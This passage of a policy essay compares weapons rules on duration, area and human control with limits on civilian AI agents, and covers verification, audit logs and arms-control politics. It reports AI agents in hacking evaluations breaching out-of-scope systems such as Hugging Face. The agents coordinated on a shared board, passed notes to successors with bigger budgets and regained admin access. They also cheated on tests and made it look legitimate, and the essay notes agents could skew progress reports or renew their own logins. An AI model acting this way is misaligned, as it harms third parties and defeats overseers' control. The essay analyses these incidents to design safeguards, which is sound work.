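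A stated limit still has some value beyond the containment that enforces it. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate when it used the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI also changed the surrounding software, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

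Instructions did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% of them took part in it.

A stated limit can make trespassing less common, and containment restricts the damage when an agent trespasses anyway. A stated limit also gives supervisors a rule to enforce. If the agent may reach only one target server, any contact with Hugging Face is a reason to stop the run, and supervisors don't need to work out what the agent was trying to achieve.

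An agent can be contained without cutting off its internet access completely. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but they did not need to open accounts or send messages to strangers. A list of approved download sites would have allowed the downloads and blocked most of the other activity, although a download request can itself carry data out. AISI is now building finer network controls, and OpenAI has restricted outgoing connections to approved destinations.

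### Would shorter runs have prevented the harm?

The Hugging Face case is the best test because OpenAI and METR published a detailed chronology of it. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July.

| Time since those runs began | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 hours | Agents reach the internet |
| About 61 hours | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins |
| About 80 hours | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
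| About 91 hours | Agents run their first command on a server there |
| About 100 hours | A large share of the agents stop |

If OpenAI had ended the whole exercise after 48 hours, it would probably have prevented this break-in. A time limit alone would have kept the agents off the internet only if it had stopped them within three hours.

A 48-hour limit on *each agent* would have been much weaker, because the project could outlast any of the agents working on it. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and they could pick up logins and methods that earlier agents had posted on the board. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor that had the same task and a much larger budget.

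The evidence partly supports shorter runs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the inquiry he worked on, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning, which OpenAI measures in units of text, not hours. A shorter run would still have left time to cheat, but less time for the projects that led to Hugging Face.

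At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but the event was close to an accidental trial of a time limit. Activity fell sharply afterwards, although METR thinks a lack of useful results also contributed. The remaining agents could still use the access already gained, and they downloaded a large private file that evening and entered source-code repositories on 13 July.

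Some of that access lasted even longer. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control. The next day, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A time limit for agents therefore needs to cover their accounts, keys and stored messages as well.

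Wiping the store did not stop the messages for long either. OpenAI had replaced it on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the first board, and found that more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing became more common during training. The behaviour may therefore have persisted in the model, and limits on a single run could not remove it from there.

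Short budgets also led agents on the board to recruit others that were close to the end of their budgets for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The recruiters reasoned that these agents had little left to lose. If every run were short, more agents would be near the end of their budgets at any moment.

Anthropic's software package shows more clearly that shorter runs don't always prevent harm. It was public for only about an hour, less than the 90 minutes the manager gave her refund agent. A very short limit might have ended the run before Mythos 5 had set up the accounts it needed. But once the package was public, stopping the agent would not have stopped other people's computers from installing it. Requiring human approval before an agent publishes software would have dealt with this risk more directly.

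### How the number of agents changed the outcome

The earlier calculation for the refund agents assumed that agents make mistakes independently, which is far from true when they can communicate. On the morning of 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

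A limit on scale should therefore apply to the number of agents that can exchange information, as well as the number running. A thousand agents in separate sandboxes are less dangerous than a thousand sharing a message board. OpenAI thought its agents were separated when they were sharing a message board.

Starting with a small batch would have helped only if someone had acted on the results. A random batch of twenty ExploitGym tasks has about a 99% chance of including at least one that no model has solved (1 − 0.78^20 ≈ 0.993). OpenAI could have watched how agents behaved on such tasks before launching thousands more. But it had in effect already run that trial, because agents had shown much of the same behaviour in May and June.

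### From hacking tests to ordinary work

The share of runs that went wrong was about 8% at AISI and 0.004% at Anthropic. Neither figure estimates the risk in ordinary use. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet, while Anthropic counted only breaches of real organisations, across a much wider collection of tests. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

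All three organisations had asked agents to attack something, and OpenAI notes that its models had reduced safeguards. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. That is only mildly reassuring, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not detected the intrusion, and businesses that use agents may be no better at detecting such activity.

The accounts also come largely from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR's inquiry is the main exception, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation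 should trace such causes and could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI have both said they intend to work with METR on independent reviews.

One earlier episode at OpenAI looks more like office work. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to get access through the package store and failed. A business's own agent might not do the same, since this happened in training and OpenAI's commercial products have further controls. But missing files are common in offices, and a business could test its agent by giving it such a task in a closed system and watching what it tries.

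## How far does the comparison between a weapon and a civilian agent hold?

Someone who calls the weapons rules a precedent for AI agents may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that the rules are a legal authority a court must follow, that the rules are a design that worked and that an engineer can copy, or that the rules prove rivals can agree on limits at all.

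The weapons rules have almost no legal authority over a civilian agent. IHL governs armed conflict, so a court deciding who pays for the refund agent's mistakes would apply contract, consumer and negligence law. Even in armed conflict, the 30-day limit on scattered anti-personnel mines does not bind the user of a loitering munition.

An engineer can copy a design from a weapon even if no law connects weapons to AI agents. To give an agent's login an expiry date, modelled on a mine's battery, the engineer needs to know only that the design worked and that agents fail in a similar way. The M85 duds in Lebanon are a reason to doubt that such designs always work.

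A successful ban can encourage another by showing that agreement is possible. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think that the 1997 landmine ban probably made the 2008 cluster munitions ban possible. But success with one weapon may be a poor guide to the next. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, criticised campaigners for treating the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. No party had broken the laser ban, but she attributes its success to the fact that it was narrow, governments understood what the lasers did, and armies could often dazzle an enemy temporarily instead. None of these conditions holds for autonomous weapons. If a rule on lasers is weak precedent for another weapon, anyone who extends a weapons rule to office software has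 to show which shared features make the rule relevant.

### What the commander and the manager have in common

The comparison rests mainly on delegation. The commander and the manager both authorise actions whose details they cannot foresee, and a limit helps both think through the possible outcomes beforehand.

Nearly all delegation, not only the use of autonomous weapons, means handing over decisions without foreseeing the particular cases. A shop owner who leaves a new assistant in charge for a day doesn't know which customers will get refunds. Businesses already limit the scale and reach of an assistant's decisions, without drawing on the law on mines, by using refund ceilings, second signatures and keys that open only some of the doors. An agent needs such limits more than the assistant does, because nobody can sue or dismiss it, and because a company can start a hundred copies that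 share one misunderstanding. Delegation is therefore a good reason to limit agents, but it doesn't show that weapons are the best model.

Supporters of the comparison can also argue that a company should not be able to blame its software, just as the ICRC holds that humans must answer for every attack. Civilian law, however, can hold a company responsible whether or not anybody was in control. An employer commonly pays for harm that its staff cause at work, even if no manager could have prevented it. The mail-order company could leave its agent unreviewed for a month and still owe money to every customer the agent had wronged. Such liability may be enough for a mistaken refund, but it is a poor substitute for control when the loss is a life, and it deters little if nobody can trace the harm.

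### Where the two cases differ

In IHL, the unit of judgement is the attack. Civilian law has no general equivalent, so it is unclear how much the manager may authorise at once. Some fields do have their own units. A bank can count payments, a hospital can count prescriptions, and the two-person check in the EU's AI Act applies to each biometric identification. Rules for agents could use these units, but they would be separate rules for payments, prescriptions and so on, rather than a general cap on what agents may do.

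The two tools also differ in purpose. A munition that works perfectly destroys something, so every use needs a justification in advance. Most uses of a refund agent do not, because its purpose is to return money to people who are owed it. Most of an agent's mistakes are also easier to repair, since Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, but a reversible mistake still stays in place until somebody notices it.

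A duration limit on an agent can let people catch its mistakes while they can still reverse them, and the time available for reversal determines how long the limit can be. A limit on a weapon cannot serve this purpose, because a strike is final at once. Suppose the payment service lets the company cancel a refund within 24 hours, and the manager needs two hours to check the agent's work and cancel the bad refunds. If the agent makes a mistake just after one review, nobody sees it until the next, so reviews can be at most 22 hours apart. An email cannot be cancelled once it is sent, so no interval is short enough and a person has to approve it first.

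The ICRC objects on ethical grounds to a machine process determining who lives or dies. Routine office work, such as finding a duplicate charge, raises no comparable concern about human dignity. Agents that rank patients or job applicants come closer, but the objection there is about who makes the decision, so shortening the agent's run would not resolve it. A shorter flight likewise does not resolve the objection to weapons that target people.

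Danger to life does not fully explain why governments insist on human control over weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two parts of the US government. The Department of Defense requires human judgement over the use of force, whereas the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed that a car needs a human driver, though some states disagreed and required safety drivers. Cars kill people too, but only when something goes wrong, and removing the driver might make that rarer. Governments seem to demand human control over weapons partly because the killing is intended. A civilian regulator would need another reason to require human control, such as evidence that supervision prevents accidents.

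Frequent review is also a bigger problem for the manager, because she uses the agent to save her own time. Suppose an eight-hour run saves her four hours of work and each review takes 15 minutes. One review at the end reduces the saving to three and three quarter hours, hourly reviews reduce it to two hours, and half-hourly reviews eliminate it. The commander also loses something if she shortens the search, for example if a radar survives and threatens her aircraft, but she is already expected under IHL to accept such losses to protect civilians.

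This objection is weaker when the agent's mistakes harm other people, such as customers who lose money so that the manager can save time. It also barely applies to limits on reach, because a login that allows refunds only on last month's payments takes her a few minutes to set up and no more time after that, however long the agent runs.

The last difference is the most serious problem with using the weapons rules as a model for AI agents. A capable agent might plan around its time limit, which a mine cannot do. In July, one of OpenAI's agents passed its notes to a successor with a much larger budget. An agent could also report its progress in a way that encourages its manager to extend the run.

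Crootof (2015) suggests treating ongoing human consent "as a form of fuel" for weapons. As with Cook's submarine hunter, the weapon would stop unless an operator regularly renewed approval. This may suit agents better than a simple timer. For example, the payment service could give the refund agent a 30-minute login that only the manager can renew, so refunds would stop if she forgot.

This works only if the agent cannot reach the renewal system. An agent that reads the company's email might find the link that renews its login. If the agent also writes the progress report the manager relies on, it can influence her decision without breaking any rule. She should therefore get her figures directly from the payment service.

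### Autonomous cyber operations

Malware that a state releases can be both a weapon and a software agent. It has no flight path, so its area of operation is whatever systems it can reach, and it may select targets long after its release. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that such operations escape both laws on AI and online platforms, which exclude states, and international humanitarian law, which assumes that a human operator directed the attack.

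Nayak and colleagues try to measure human control over these operations. They give each one a score from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted average:

- *Understand*: how well the state has studied the system's behaviour (weight 0.25).
- *Predict*: whether it can list the targets in advance (0.25).
- *Override*: whether somebody can abort the operation at any time (0.30).
- *Time*: how long people have between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible (0.10).
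- *Audit*: whether a log survives that outsiders can review (0.10).

The pass mark depends on *p*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and on *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

pass mark = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*).

If *R* is 15, the pass mark is 0.875 when *p* is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The table shows four of the eleven real operations and one invented system.

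| Operation | Suspected state | Predict | Override | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, long-term access to US infrastructure | China | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Stuxnet, sabotage of Iranian centrifuges | United States and Israel | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| NotPetya, data-wiping malware | Russia | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| WannaCry, ransomware | North Korea | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Invented network-defence system | None | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

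All eleven real operations fail, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. The invented system, which has an independent review, full logs and a working off switch, passes if *p* is 0.90 or lower.

The low scores are hard to interpret because they reflect secrecy as well as control. States do not publish manuals for their malware, and Nayak and colleagues use the lower score where public information is missing. A military that had built an excellent off switch and kept it secret could score near zero for override. This downward bias favours their negative finding, which is that the scores are low, although they say it does the opposite.

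A more serious problem is that the pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian, which implies that an attacker can make up for that chance with better logs and a better off switch. IHL forbids directing an attack at a civilian object however well the attacker controls the weapon, yet a system with perfect scores would pass even when *p* is 1. IHL also sets no ratio of 15 to 1, and it is unclear why such a ratio should determine how good an off switch has to be. Nayak and colleagues do call their weights, scores and ratio illustrative, and warn that passing does not prove compliance.

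The overall score is an average, so high scores elsewhere can also hide a weak off switch. Perfect scores on four dimensions and 0.60 for override give 0.88, just above the 0.875 pass mark. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require a system to meet the standard on each dimension. Their invented system then passes only up to a *p* of 0.85, its score for prediction, instead of 0.90.

The choice of cases is also questionable. Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds intrusion because people directed the actions, but their account of Volt Typhoon, which describes access lasting at least five years, does not show that software chose the targets.

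Nayak and colleagues also had three copies of a language model score the cases separately. The copies agreed closely, but copies of one model may share the same errors. They scored every real operation at 0.37 or lower and the invented system at 0.80 to 0.82, so even the invented system failed at a *p* of 0.85. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves open whether any usable system would pass.

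The five dimensions are still useful as a list of questions. Nayak and colleagues think EU auditors could apply them to the software that recommends posts on social media. The manager could also apply them to her refund agent, but she could not use the pass mark, because it depends on military advantage and civilian status.

The dimensions also leave out how long an operation may run and how many copies of the software may exist. Volt Typhoon scores highest of the real operations despite lasting for years. For malware that copies itself, the number of copies may matter most. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. A time limit would have contained such malware only if it were very short, whereas a cap on copying would have limited the spread directly.

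Defensive systems are the hardest case because their users value them for acting faster than people can. Many are designed without a real-time override. Nayak and colleagues do not settle whether this is a fault or whether defensive systems need a separate standard. Their invented system suggests a compromise, since it may disrupt or destroy things only inside its owner's networks.

### Can anyone check a limit that exists only in software?

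Two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered how to verify a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. They warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous mode. They therefore proposed checking each use of force afterwards:

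1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the command, and codes for the operator and the commander.
2. A tamper-proof device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anybody changes the record.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the code from the console.
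4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes during regular visits, while the state keeps the records.

If another state alleges that a machine chose the target, the accused state can produce the record. Inspectors check that the record matches the stored code and that the command came before the shot. The codes alone reveal nothing about tactics.

A match shows that nobody altered the record after the box sealed it, but not that the operator understood the screen. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult. The scheme cannot record a weapon that a state has never registered. To find such weapons, they rely on facility inspections and national intelligence, which they argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* should reveal any banned activity large enough to pose a strategic threat.

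Their treaty would forbid the valley munition, since nobody selects its target. But the console record could help verify limits on duration and area. A sealed record made at launch would hold the commander's box, timer and latest images, and an investigator could compare them with the time and place of the strike. The record would also be evidence of what she knew, which examining the munition cannot provide. The second glass box would be less useful, because the munition has no radio link and destroys the glass box when it strikes.

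Checking the software in advance is harder. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" missile can look just like a "dumb" one. Inspectors could read the code, but after they left, the state could quickly install a different version on many weapons at once. Continuous monitoring might solve this one day. Inspections can also expose a state's weaknesses to a rival. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats this trade-off between transparency and security as part of any agreement that involves monitoring.

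Another approach is to restrict features that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change, such as a weapon's size, endurance or payload. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, rather than only those with nuclear warheads, for similar reasons. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this approach for AI weapons in general, and it suits limits on duration, area and scale unusually well. A munition with fuel for 90 minutes cannot search for six hours, its fuel also limits its range, and a single warhead allows only one strike. However, the same rule would also restrict remotely piloted munitions, which may need no such limit.

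The computing an agent uses is its nearest equivalent to a weapon's fuel, and providers often meter it for billing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urges AI labs to try measuring the computing behind a project in great detail, and points out that a chip's maximum number of operations per second is known. Computing is a fair proxy for how much work agents have done, but a poor one for harm, because deleting a database takes very little of it.

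Logs give civilian regulators a better option. If the refund agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company handles the agent's requests, so part of the record is outside the user's control even without a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI, and research into third-party audits. A domestic regulator can also order a company to open its records. Because the regulator is not a military rival, spying is less of a concern, though the logs may contain trade secrets and customers' private data.

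The provider's logs show the commands a model issued, but not necessarily whether the customer's software carried them out. Anthropic's logs, for example, do not reliably show how long a customer's agent has run. If a company runs a downloadable model on its own machines, there may be no log outside the company.

Gubrud and Altmann's idea of matching records from both ends would help here. The payment service logs every refund, and the company's approval system logs every authorisation. A refund with no earlier authorisation is a sign that something went wrong, whatever the agent's own log contains. An inspector could check a cap on refunds from the payment service's records alone. Limits on scale and reach should be easier to verify for many civilian agents than for weapons, though verifying a limit on running time still depends on whoever operates the agent.

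### Which political lessons apply to companies and regulators?

Most writing on arms control as a model for AI concerns military uses, and even there, scholars disagree about how useful the model is. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a split between those who think nuclear analogies help explain strategic competition in AI and those who think they distract from what is new. Horowitz and Macdonald argue that many of the conditions that helped the campaign to ban landmines succeed are different for autonomous weapons.

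Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, takes a more hopeful view of the nuclear record. He finds that institutions built around a norm can slow a weapon's spread, and organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. But he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from how the parts of a complex system interact. He therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

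The point about accidents applies to companies at least as well as to armies. A reviewer who examined OpenAI's agents one at a time could easily have missed what they were doing together at Hugging Face. This is a reason to separate agents rather than add reviews.

The CCW's consensus rule has no counterpart in domestic law. A parliament can outvote objectors, and a company can limit its own agents without anyone else's agreement. Enforcement also differs. Brundage and colleagues describe arms control as regulation without an outside authority to compel obedience, so states rely on the fear that others will respond in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an arms agreement's legal status seems to have little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Within a country, legal status matters a great deal, because a regulator can penalise one company while its competitors keep obeying the rule.

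AI companies that tried to agree on limits among themselves would be in a position closer to that of states, but with competition law as an extra obstacle. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can cause problems for cooperation between rival AI labs. American courts generally rule against agreements between competitors to restrict output and have rejected safety as a defence, although some forms of cooperation are lawful. A pact to cap how many agents customers may run could look like such a restriction. A cap imposed by a regulator would probably be legally safer for the companies.

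Military advantage has a commercial counterpart. Scharre and Lamberth rank a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to control it. Crootof draws on her own research and a study by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that favour banning a weapon, and finds that only one of them, civil society's engagement, supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Armed forces already use such weapons, and some react faster than any person could. She still thinks states may regulate weapons they refuse to ban, as they did with nuclear weapons.

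AI agents are also fast, valuable and already in use, so companies will probably accept limits that interfere little with the agents' work, such as expiring logins, more readily than limits on running time. But agents should be easier to regulate than weapons, because a domestic regulator mostly restricts other people's software, while governments at the CCW negotiate over their own arsenals. This advantage may not hold if the government thinks it would fall behind another country's AI industry.

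Most limits on duration and area are rules on how to use a weapon, and such rules have a worse record in arms control than complete bans. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans, such as the one on poison gas, have mostly held, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers in some circumstances but not others broke down in wartime, when restraint proved impractical.

Civilian law contains many complicated rules on use, and people mostly follow them. Many countries limit how long a lorry driver may drive before resting, and require a device in the cab to record driving time. These limits are a closer model for a cap on an agent's running time than any treaty on mines. They exist because drivers get tired, and although an agent does not, the person reviewing its work does.

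Definitions cause trouble for both treaties and statutes. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A 1907 ban on dropping explosives from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", and Crootof thinks this phrase may have discouraged states from ratifying the ban. A definition can also be too narrow, as South Korea's may be if it covers only fully automated systems.

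Scharre and Lamberth advise that early rules on a new weapon should focus on its intended effect rather than technical details that may change. For AI agents, this suggests regulating the action. For example, a rule could require a second approval for any refund above a set sum, whether a person or a program starts it. Such a rule would not need to define an agent.

Domestic law also has an advantage when lawmakers agree on a principle without a number, as states did at the CCW, because they can give a regulator or a standards body the power to set the figures later. The CCW has no such body, so any one party can keep a number out of its principle. Crootof had recommended that states begin in a similar way, with a framework treaty whose general principles many could accept, followed by protocols on the disputed points. She admitted that this might only postpone the argument.
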